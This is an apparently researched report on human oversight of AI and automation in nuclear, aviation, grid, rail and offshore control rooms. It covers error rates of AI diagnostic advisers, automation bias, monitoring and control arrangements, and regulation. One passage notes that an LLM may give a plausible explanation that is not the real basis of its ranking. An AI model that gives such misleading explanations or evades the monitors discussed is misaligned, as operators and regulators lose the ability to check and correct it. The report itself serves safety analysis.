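Task analysis then has to include the time spent checking. Suppose the crew has ten minutes to isolate the damaged generator, isolation takes four minutes, and checking each proposed cause takes two. The crew can check all three causes and still isolate the generator on time, but with no margin. If isolation takes seven minutes, the crew can check only one cause, probably the one at the top of the list. The adviser would then belong with the systems whose output nobody can verify in time, even though a person still makes the decision.

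### Estimating the risk of wrong advice

In 2024, the CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC stated that no method existed for quantifying the failure probability of an AI component. Engineers can estimate a valve's failure probability by counting failures among many similar valves, but a retrained AI model is in effect a new component. Its errors may also be concentrated in unusual situations, when the crew most needs help.

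In the table's invented example, one upset in ten is hard to diagnose, and the crew is much more likely to misdiagnose an upset when the adviser does.

| | Ordinary upsets | Hard upsets | All upsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The adviser ranks the right cause first | 99% | 49% | 94% |
| The crew is wrong without an adviser | 4% | 40% | 7.6% |
| The crew is wrong after correct advice | 1% | 10% | 1.5% |
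| The crew is wrong after incorrect advice | 30% | 80% | 73% |
| The crew is wrong with the adviser, overall | 1.3% | 46% | 5.7% |

The adviser reduces misdiagnosis on average, from 7.6% to 5.7%, but increases it in hard upsets, from 40% to 46%. An owner can't tell from the average alone whether the adviser makes the plant safer, because that depends on which upsets could damage the core. A PRA models accidents separately, so the analyst should use 46% for a tube rupture with failed monitors.

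Bye thinks existing methods of human reliability analysis are adequate for AI, because most modern ones start from the human role, and AI may not create failure modes that other automation lacks. He is probably right about the kinds of failure, since crews misdiagnosed accidents long before AI, but their probabilities are harder to estimate. With SPAR-H, an analyst can raise the estimated probability of human error to account for a misleading interface, but can't derive the probability that a given AI adviser will mislead the crew in a given accident.

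The adviser can also make operators' errors less independent. If a second operator would normally miss 10% of the first one's mistakes, SPAR-H's adjustment for high dependence raises that to 55% when both have read the same wrong diagnosis. Plants that use the same model may all get the same wrong advice.

The owner can work around the missing probability by assuming that the adviser is always wrong. In the example, the crew would then misdiagnose 80% of hard upsets. If the plant still met its safety criteria, the owner would not need to know how often the adviser fails. If it didn't, safety would depend on the adviser being right, and the owner would need much better evidence of how reliable the adviser is.

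### Explanations that the crew can check

The adviser's explanation for ruling out a tube rupture is wrong, although it is clear and relevant. It may also not be the real basis for the ranking, because an LLM can generate a plausible reason for an answer it reached another way. Better explanations of the same kind may not protect the crew. Stein cites a study of clinicians in which biased AI advice lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

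Bye distinguishes transparency about how a system works inside from transparency about the reasons for its conclusions. He does not expect AI to provide the first, but thinks the second may be achievable. In a control room, operators need to be able to verify those reasons. The display could list the evidence for and against each cause, taken directly from the instruments, and note that the radiation monitors are out of order. Conventional software should produce that note from the monitors' fault signals, so that it doesn't depend on the AI detecting the problem.

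Crews also need practice in rejecting wrong advice. Bye suggests what he calls a wild idea, having an LLM mix good and bad advice at random to keep operators alert. Bainbridge's objection to staging computer failures applies here too, because operators in a working plant would stop trusting the adviser. The idea is much more attractive in a simulator, where trainers can include wrong advice without anyone acting on it in the plant.

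### Testing outputs that vary

Integrated system validation depends on every crew facing the same problem, but an LLM can answer the same question differently each time. If it ranked the tube rupture first for five crews and third for the other three, the evaluators would in effect have tested two different aids, and might mistake a difference in the software for a difference between the crews.

The team could instead test the adviser and the crews separately. Engineers would first run the adviser on many simulated upsets without a crew, to estimate how often it is wrong and in which conditions. Evaluators would then show every crew the same recorded output, including wrong diagnoses that the adviser produced, and measure how often crews follow the wrong diagnoses. This method doesn't work as well for a conversational adviser, because its answers depend on what each crew asks.

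The first test can use far more cases than any trial with crews, so it can reach the 300 or so successes needed to confirm a failure rate below 1%. But Bye contrasts an AI that is right 94% of the time with nuclear process control, where failure rates are around one in a million. To demonstrate that rate, engineers would need about three million correct answers in a row, all from upsets that fairly represent what could happen in the plant, because repeating a single upset would show only that the adviser is consistent.

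The small number of crews again limits the second test. Even if all eight crews reject a wrong diagnosis, that is weak evidence of how other crews would respond. Operators in a working plant may also be more likely to follow a wrong diagnosis after a year with an adviser that was nearly always right.

### After an update

The three regulators warn that when an AI system adapts to new data, earlier tests can quickly become obsolete. An unchanged system can also perform worse if new pumps or a different fuel make the plant's readings unlike the data the system was trained on.

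If a supplier released four versions a year and each needed a trial with eight crews, the owner would have to find 32 crews a year. It is more practical to keep one approved version in the control room and replace it rarely. Before each replacement, engineers can rerun the stored upsets and look for cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. They should repeat the crew trials if the new version changes what operators do or how they are likely to respond. Even a change in wording could require new trials. If the adviser starts to write "the cause is a coolant leak" instead of "a coolant leak is possible", crews may follow it more readily even though its accuracy is the same.

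Owners also have to monitor the crew for complacency. Stein proposes tracking how often regulatory reviewers accept AI output and whether they find errors inserted on purpose. Plants could do the same with operators during simulator training. If crews accepted 50% of the adviser's wrong diagnoses last year and 70% this year, the control room would have become less safe even though the software had not changed.

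### Whether conventional systems can carry the safety claim

Because nobody can reliably estimate how likely an AI component is to fail, regulators and researchers suggest basing the safety case on the equipment around it. The three regulators describe conventional software that restricts an AI system's inputs and outputs. If every output the software allows is safe, the AI can fail without causing harm. Bye gives the example of a machine learning system that controls the level in a tank at a chemical plant. In a nuclear plant, engineers could limit such a controller to a few inputs and outputs and test it for that use, while separate safety systems handled the consequences of a failure.

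This argument is convincing for AI that operates equipment. If an AI feedwater controller could move its valve only within a safe range, and an independent system could trip the reactor, the controller could do little to endanger the core.

The diagnostic adviser can mislead the crew into operating equipment wrongly, even though it looks even safer by the same standard because it controls no equipment itself. If operators wrongly believe that the coolant is leaking into the containment building, they may leave generator B's steam valve open, and radioactive steam will continue to escape. The crew at Three Mile Island likewise reduced the emergency cooling after misreading the plant's condition. Limits on an adviser's outputs can't prevent this kind of mistake, because the operators are using their own authority over the plant.

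How much harm bad advice from an AI system can do depends on the plant. At a self-reliant-mitigation facility under Part 53, credible human errors can't disable the features that control an accident, so bad advice should do much less damage. At a large pressurized water reactor, the crew has to isolate the damaged steam generator, so safety depends on the diagnosis.

Designers can reduce the problem by adding an interlock that blocks some wrong actions, although it may also block a necessary one that nobody anticipated. They can also make the adviser wait until the crew has entered its own diagnosis, which protects independent judgement but takes time. Conventional software can warn the crew when the top-ranked cause conflicts with a reading, but it would give no warning in the tube rupture, because the faulty monitors show normal radiation, which agrees with the false diagnosis.

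The three regulators also recommend the simplest technology that meets the need. A conventional table of symptoms might diagnose familiar accidents as well as an AI adviser would. The case for AI is therefore strongest in unfamiliar upsets, where there is the least test evidence that its advice is right.

The owner of a plant that depends on its crew has to show that the AI can't directly operate equipment in a dangerous way and that crews recover from the AI's wrong advice in time. Engineers can demonstrate the first largely from the design, but the second requires trials with operators.

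### AI that writes and reviews safety analyses

Companies also use AI to prepare the analyses that determine whether a plant is safe. TerraPower, which is building a reactor in Wyoming, uses it to check plans and designs and to help with licensing documents, its founder Bill Gates said in Cowboy State Daily's *Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?* (2026). The NRC also uses AI. By 2024, its staff had identified 36 possible uses within the agency for the AI tools then available, and it now says AI can strengthen its review of complex licence applications.

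The strongest critique comes from Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf in AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025). Both support nuclear energy, but they argue that developers misunderstand the purpose of licensing documents. A company writes a safety analysis so that the people responsible for a hazard learn to understand and control it, and the document records that understanding. If an LLM writes the document, those people may not gain the understanding it is supposed to record. Guerra and Khlaaf add that a tiny mistake in a safety document can be catastrophic. AI Now's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* calls for a federal ban on generative AI in nuclear permitting.

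Developers and laboratory scientists reply that experts remain in charge. Jackson Harter of Idaho National Laboratory told Cowboy State Daily that AI can get a document "between 70 and 90% of the way there", but that the expert must then examine it and is responsible for the result. The time saved can go into developing and testing safety measures. Laura de Sousa Oliveira, who leads a University of Wyoming project on heat flow in nuclear fuel, said her team's LLM will link established computer models and catch common errors, but will not invent physics or make decisions.

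AI Now's point about understanding is stronger than its point about accuracy. Some of its evidence on accuracy comes from tests of 2024 models, and current models are much more capable. But even a perfect draft could leave an engineer unable to explain why the plant is safe. The reply addresses this only if the expert actually examines the draft, which is harder to keep doing when the drafts are good. Bye once had Microsoft's Copilot write a paper from his abstract. The paper argued at length that AI redefines the boundaries of plant operation, and after thinking it over, he disagreed and discarded it. An engineer who has never worked through a hazard analysis may not know the subject well enough to reject a draft in this way.

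A total ban would also stop people from using AI as an additional check. If engineers write an analysis themselves and then ask an AI system to look for errors, they still understand the analysis and may find something they missed. However, they may check their own work less carefully because they expect the software to catch their mistakes.

Stein studies this danger, a form of automation bias, in regulatory review. Reviewers have months instead of seconds, and several people examine the same application, which should help. But they may also get used to software that is nearly always right, lose the skill to work without it, and assume that a colleague has checked. In an experiment that Stein cites, teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems that automation had failed to flag.

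If the applicant and the NRC both rely on AI, they may also miss the same errors. Suppose that the applicant's experts miss 20% of the errors in a draft and the NRC's reviewers miss 50% of those that are left. If the two checks are independent, 10% of the original errors remain. If both groups use the same model and overlook the same errors, as many as 20% could remain.

Stein proposes safeguards rather than a ban. For conclusions that matter to safety, a qualified reviewer would form a view before seeing the AI's. Every AI finding would include a link to its evidence and an indication of its uncertainty, a named person would be responsible for each judgement, and staff would regularly do some reviews without AI. These measures would use some of the time AI saves, so Stein limits the independent check to findings where an undetected error would be serious.

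The list of important human actions is a good candidate for that check. An AI system that drafted the list from earlier applications could easily leave out a task that is new to the plant, such as calibrating the sensor that starts a backup pump. The draft might still read well, and a reviewer who saw it first would have less reason to look for missing tasks.

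## Air traffic, power grid, rail and offshore control rooms

Air traffic controllers, grid dispatchers, train dispatchers and offshore operators also receive new automation, but few of them work under a regulator that monitors its design from the first list of functions to the last crew trial. The table compares typical arrangements, with the US nuclear process for reference.

| Control room | Who allocates functions | What sets the amount of work | Check before use | Who approves |
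|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear (US) | Licence applicant | Risk analysis and important human actions | Crews run scenarios with the complete design | NRC |
| Air traffic (EU) | Service provider and its suppliers | Consequences of failure and, for AI, the AI's authority | Safety assessment of equipment, procedures and people | Aviation authority |
| Power grid (North America) | Grid company | Mostly the company's judgement | No required crew test of the whole design | Nobody in advance, though regulators enforce reliability standards |
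| Rail (EU) | Company proposing the change | Whether the change is "significant" | Risk assessment, checked by an independent body | The company, with official authorisation for some equipment |
| Offshore (Norway) | Operating company | The company's risk analyses | Design reviews and scenario analysis | The company, with the regulator's consent to start operations |

### How Europe classifies AI in aviation

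The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) drafts the EU's aviation safety rules. A March 2024 EASA concept paper classifies AI applications by how much authority the user keeps. EASA based the classes on the four stages of information processing described by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens.

| Class | What the AI does | User's authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Gathers or analyses information | Full | Predicting whether a climbing aircraft will conflict with another |
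| 1B | Supports a decision | Full | Suggesting an order for arriving aircraft |
| 2A | Acts under the user's direction | Full | Detecting and resolving conflicts while a controller can overrule each step |
| 2B | Decides and acts under supervision, sharing tasks | Partial | A virtual co-pilot |
| 3A | Decides and acts, with a person who can step in when alerted | Limited | One person managing several drones |
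| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | None | A fully autonomous air traffic sector |

The class stays fixed, unlike the configuration of an adaptive system. If software usually gives advice but can sometimes act for the controller, its developer has to classify it by the most authority it can use, so a company can't choose a low class because the AI seldom uses its full authority. When in doubt, the developer assumes the higher class.

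Higher classes require more human factors work. For 1A, EASA considers existing guidance on interfaces sufficient. From 1B upwards, the developer also has to work out what explanation the user needs, in how much detail and when. For 2A, the developer has to define roles and give the user feedback on what the AI has done. A 2B system needs much more, because the person and the AI can exchange tasks during operation. The system has to show the user how it represents the situation, accept the user's rejection of a proposal, and warn a user who is making a poor decision under time pressure.

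One of these objectives covers faults in the AI's inputs and equipment. EASA gives the example of an AI system that issues clearances to aircraft by radio. It should be able to detect that the transmitter has failed and that no aircraft has received its messages. The developer should also assess whether users will lose skills, and involve users' representatives from planning to approval.

EU certification rules require designers of large aircraft to prevent crew errors and help crews recover from them, but EASA found no requirement in the main regulation on air traffic services to build human factors into equipment design. A provider that changes its system must assess the safety of the people, procedures and equipment involved, and the authority approves the change. The provider could show that a new display is safe enough without considering whether a different division of work would suit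 controllers better. EASA refers providers to the European air traffic research programme's separate guidance on human performance.

#### Setting requirements without a failure probability

Aviation engineers usually assign software an assurance level based on how serious a failure would be, rather than estimating how often it will fail. The level sets how rigorously they must develop and check the software. They can therefore decide how much evidence to require without first entering a doubtful failure rate in a risk model, which avoids part of the problem that nuclear analysts face with AI.

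EASA still wants developers to measure the probability of each AI failure relevant to safety. As the diagnostic adviser showed, such a measurement is only as reliable as the sample of situations behind it. EASA therefore also restricts air traffic software that learned from labelled examples, initially accepting it only at the two less demanding of four assurance levels. It also prohibits the approved model from learning in service.

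#### The rules of 2025 and 2026

EASA published its first proposed AI specifications, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 and presents them as aviation's response to the EU AI Act. They cover Levels 1 and 2 and exclude systems whose failure could be catastrophic, according to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary on a drone-training site. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal was due in 2026 to apply the general framework to each part of aviation. EASA's terms of reference list the rules on air traffic services, ground equipment and controller licensing among those affected.

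In June 2026 the agency also released a draft of its next concept paper, open for comment until 12 August. The draft (EASA, 2026) extends the guidance to Level 3 and to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. A blog post on the draft, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), describes two substitutes for constant human supervision: "remote oversight", in which a person intervenes only after an alert, and "delegated oversight", in which a separate technical system does the monitoring.

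A remote supervisor and a second system both depend on something detecting the problem. The supervisor won't be alerted if the fault also disables the alert, and the second system gives little protection if it misses the same problems as the first. In a paper for a September conference, EASA (2026) warned that putting a person in the loop is not enough, and advised authorities to ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal operations. Two failures of non-AI software show why that question matters.

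### The flight plan that stopped two computers

On 28 August 2023, NATS, the main provider of air traffic control in the UK, received a valid flight plan from Los Angeles to Paris. The route included two navigation points with the same three-letter code, one in North Dakota and the other in France. The software that extracts the UK part of each route matched the wrong point and produced an impossible route in which the aircraft left UK airspace before entering it.

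According to NATS's preliminary report, the flight plan arrived at 08:32. The software shut itself down to avoid sending bad data to controllers. The backup then processed the same plan and shut down too. The whole sequence took less than 20 seconds. The backup protected NATS against a broken computer but not against a mistake in the software that both computers ran. Similarly, a faulty sensor can cause both a reactor's automation and its crew to err when both rely on it.

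Controllers still had about four hours of stored flight data, so the engineers had until roughly 12:30 to restore the system before people would have to supply the data by hand. They restored it at 14:27, almost six hours after the failure.

The final report of the independent review for the UK Civil Aviation Authority, published in November 2024, traced much of the delay to the arrangements for engineering support. The engineer on call was working remotely over a public holiday and took about an hour and a half to reach the site for a full restart. More than four hours passed before anyone asked the software's manufacturer for help. Controllers kept aircraft safely apart by limiting traffic, but the failure disrupted the journeys of more than 700,000 passengers.

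The software had handled over 15 million flight plans before this one, so the engineers had little reason to expect this fault and no practice in recovering from it. A trial that tested only the controllers would have missed this weakness, because engineers, one of them at home, had to take over. The NRC's Part 53 also covers the people who keep safety equipment available, so it would have given reviewers a reason to look at a comparable support team.

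### The silent alarms in Ohio

On 14 August 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, failed without the dispatchers knowing. The US-Canada Power System Outage Task Force reconstructed the afternoon's events in its final report of April 2004.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | The last valid alarm arrives, and the alarm software then stops working |
| 14:32 | A neighbouring company phones about a line that has tripped and reconnected, for which FirstEnergy's dispatchers have no alarm |
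| 14:54 | The backup server fails, 13 minutes after the main one |
| 15:05 | The first of three high-voltage lines touches a tree and disconnects |
| 15:08 | Computer staff restart the server but don't check with the dispatchers that the alarms work |
| 15:41 | The third line disconnects |
| 15:42 | A dispatcher tells the computer staff that something is wrong |
| 16:06 | Another major line disconnects, and the failure spreads out of control |

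The blackout affected about 50 million people. The Task Force's investigators estimated that cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 16:06 could have prevented the cascade. The dispatchers took 88 minutes to recognise that their alarms were not working, which left them 24 minutes before that deadline to understand the state of the grid and act. Deciding to black out part of a city would have been hard because their picture of the grid was more than an hour out of date.

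The dispatchers received warnings by phone, but they relied too heavily on the absence of alarms on their screens. A screen without alarms looks the same whether the grid is healthy or the alarm software has failed. FirstEnergy's failure to keep trees away from its lines also contributed to the blackout. Still, a working alarm at 15:05 would have given the dispatchers an hour to respond instead of 24 minutes.

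Separate software that checks whether the alarm system is still running would have helped. North American reliability standards later required a monitor that notifies operators when the alarm processor fails. The nuclear industry's method of writing test scenarios would also have exposed the problem, because it includes cases where displays and automation fail without warning.

The two cases differ partly because the operators had different fallback options. When NATS lost its software, it could accept fewer flights. A railway can usually stop its trains, and an offshore platform can shut down production. A grid has to balance supply and demand every second, so its dispatchers can't stop the process while they work out what has happened.

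### AI advice for grid and rail dispatchers

The European research project AI4REALNET is developing AI assistants for power grids, railways and air traffic. The EU's CORDIS page on the project, *AI for REAL-world NetWork operation*, describes three degrees of shared control, beginning with full human control. CORDIS also lists a report on how to evaluate and test the assistants.

For the grid, AI4REALNET (2026) combines an assistant, the Grid2Op simulator and a screen that shows the dispatcher the assistant's advice. The assistant uses reinforcement learning: it tries actions on the simulated grid, such as changing how lines connect at a substation, and learns which ones prevent overloads. It might propose moving power from a line close to its limit onto two others. The dispatcher would need to see how much power each line would then carry and whether the grid could keep operating if a line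 failed.

The assistant also has an alarm function, which Grid2Op provides so that an AI agent can warn people when it predicts that it will lose control of the grid. Grid2Op limits how often the agent can raise the alarm. The alarm addresses the takeover problem more directly than explaining each recommendation does, because it gives the dispatcher time to prepare. But the agent can warn only of trouble it detects. The Ohio alarm software could not have reported its own failure, so a dispatcher would still need a separate check on the assistant and its data.

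A high score in the simulator shows that the agent can keep a simulated grid running. As with the nuclear adviser, researchers have to test separately how dispatchers respond to its advice. That test should include cases where the simulator's model of the grid is wrong, since an agent trained on the model will share its errors.

#### Rail's test for a significant change

EU railways already have a way to scale the work without a complete model of accidents. Under Regulation 402/2013, a company that wants to change the railway first asks whether the change could affect safety. If so, it uses expert judgement to decide whether the change is significant, based on six criteria: the worst credible consequence of failure, novelty, complexity, how easily people can monitor the change, whether they can reverse it, and its combined effect with earlier changes.

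An AI assistant that reschedules trains after a breakdown would be novel and complex, but a railway could easily switch it off. If the signalling system still prevented two trains from occupying the same section of track, a bad schedule would cause delays rather than a collision. The railway might then reasonably judge the change not significant, provided it also considered what dispatchers would do under pressure if the schedule collapsed.

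For a significant change, the company can control each hazard by following an accepted code of practice, comparing the system with a similar one already in use, or estimating the risk explicitly. An independent body assesses how the company applied the process. The first two options are useful where no one has reliable numbers, but least useful for AI advice, because it has few established codes and few systems in long service to compare with.

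### Offshore platforms and the CRIOP method

Norway's offshore regulator, Havtil, sets mostly performance-based rules. It recommends standards for meeting them, but a company can use another solution if it can document an equally good result. ISO 11064, the main international standard for control rooms, covers many industries. Its first part sets out a design process similar to the nuclear one. Designers clarify the goals, analyse functions, allocate them to people or machines, define the tasks and organise the jobs. They then verify and validate the results before drawing up the conceptual design. A team that follows this order checks the division of work between people and machines much earlier than one that waits for the final crew trials.

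CRIOP (crisis intervention and operability analysis), a method from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, helps a company check its control room design. It combines checklists on topics such as layout, alarms, procedures and training with a scenario analysis. Operators, designers and safety specialists do the scenario analysis together, with a facilitator. They draw a diagram with a row for each person or system and time running from left to right. At each important event, they ask whether the operator could notice it, understand it, decide what to do and do it.

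A hypothetical gas leak illustrates the analysis. The platform's automation shuts down production and opens valves to release the pressure safely, but one valve sticks.

| Time | Event | Question from the group | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Detectors find gas, and the automation stops production | Can the operator see where the leak began? | The first alarm disappears under 60 later ones |
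| 0:30 | The automation orders three valves to open, but one stays shut | Does the operator know that it stayed shut? | The screen shows the order, not the valve's position |
| 2:00 | The operator asks a technician to check the valve | Does the operator know where the gas is? | The gas map is on another screen |
| 4:00 | The operator opens a backup valve | Can the operator reach the control in time? | Only the shift leader has permission to use it |

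The group then proposes remedies. Designers could add a position sensor to the valve and put the gas map beside the valve display, and managers could give the operator permission to open the backup. Each remedy needs a named person and a deadline. The second weak point is the same fault as in the valve light at Three Mile Island, and the group can find it from drawings before anyone builds the screen.

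CRIOP is an inexpensive way to find problems, and it draws on operators' knowledge of the work. But the participants already know that the valve is stuck, and the times on the diagram are estimates. The method can show that an operator has no way to notice the fault, but a simulator trial is needed to establish how many operators would notice it on a better screen.

SINTEF also studied automated drilling for the Norwegian regulator in a 2020 report on human-centred design. Drilling needs the same kind of scenario analysis, but for a different reason. The driller and the automation may both be controlling well pressure, so the diagram has to show which one is in control at each moment.

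### What the EU AI Act requires

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system has to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee it must be able to:

- understand its capacities and limits, and detect anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
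- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely.

Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A dispatcher who needs a manager's permission to reject the AI's advice probably lacks that authority.

High-risk systems include AI used as a safety component in managing and operating road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Council of the EU calls the notion of a "safety component" decisive for this classification. AI that disconnects an overloaded line to protect people or equipment would probably qualify. An assistant that only recommends cheaper ways to route power is a less clear case, although bad advice could contribute to an overload.

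For most critical infrastructure, the provider assesses its own compliance without outside approval. An amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

Aviation and rail equipment covered by the EU's existing product safety laws is regulated differently. Lawmakers must consider the Act's requirements when they write new rules for those sectors, which is why EASA is writing its own specifications. This also gives EASA some room to consider delegated oversight. Article 14 itself calls for oversight by natural persons, so a second computer would not satisfy it.

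The list of abilities in Article 14 is sensible, but the Act doesn't specify how many crews to test, which scenarios to use or how quickly operators must regain control. A provider could supply a stop button and good instructions without testing whether a tired dispatcher uses them in time. Grid companies could test this by running crew trials like those in the nuclear industry.

### Which nuclear methods transfer

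Most of the twelve activities in NUREG-0711 need no probabilistic risk assessment. A grid company can list its functions, time its dispatchers' tasks, compare displays with guidelines and test crews on simulated failures in a training simulator. It can repeat these tests after a software update.

Some ways of choosing important human actions also transfer. Grid operators plan for the loss of any single major line or generator. In 2003, reliability rules required them to return the grid, within 30 minutes of such a loss, to a state in which it could survive the next one. This closely resembles a deterministically credited action at a nuclear plant, which has a defined event, a required response and a deadline. Even without knowing how often lines fail, a designer can ask what information the dispatcher needs to meet the deadline.

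The numerical methods are much harder to transfer. Fussell-Vesely importance, risk achievement worth and the NRC's regions of acceptable risk all require a model that connects a person's failure to a measured harm. Offshore companies use quantitative risk analysis, and aircraft designers work to numerical safety targets, but neither generally fully describes what control room crews do. On a grid or in a busy airspace, the consequences of a mistake also change from hour to hour with demand, weather and traffic, so an importance value might be useless a few hours after it is calculated.

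For the same reason, a company without such a model would have little basis for claiming that its control room has no important human actions and cutting its human factors work as a result.

Companies without a mature risk model can assume the automation has failed and compare the time people need to take over with the time they have. NATS's stored data would have run out almost two hours before the engineers restored the system, and in Ohio most of the available time had passed before the dispatchers knew they had to take over. This comparison leaves out likelihood, so it can't rank every hazard or justify accepting a small increase in risk. But it can identify a takeover that people can't complete in time, and a company can check the estimate by switching off the automation in a simulator without telling the crew.
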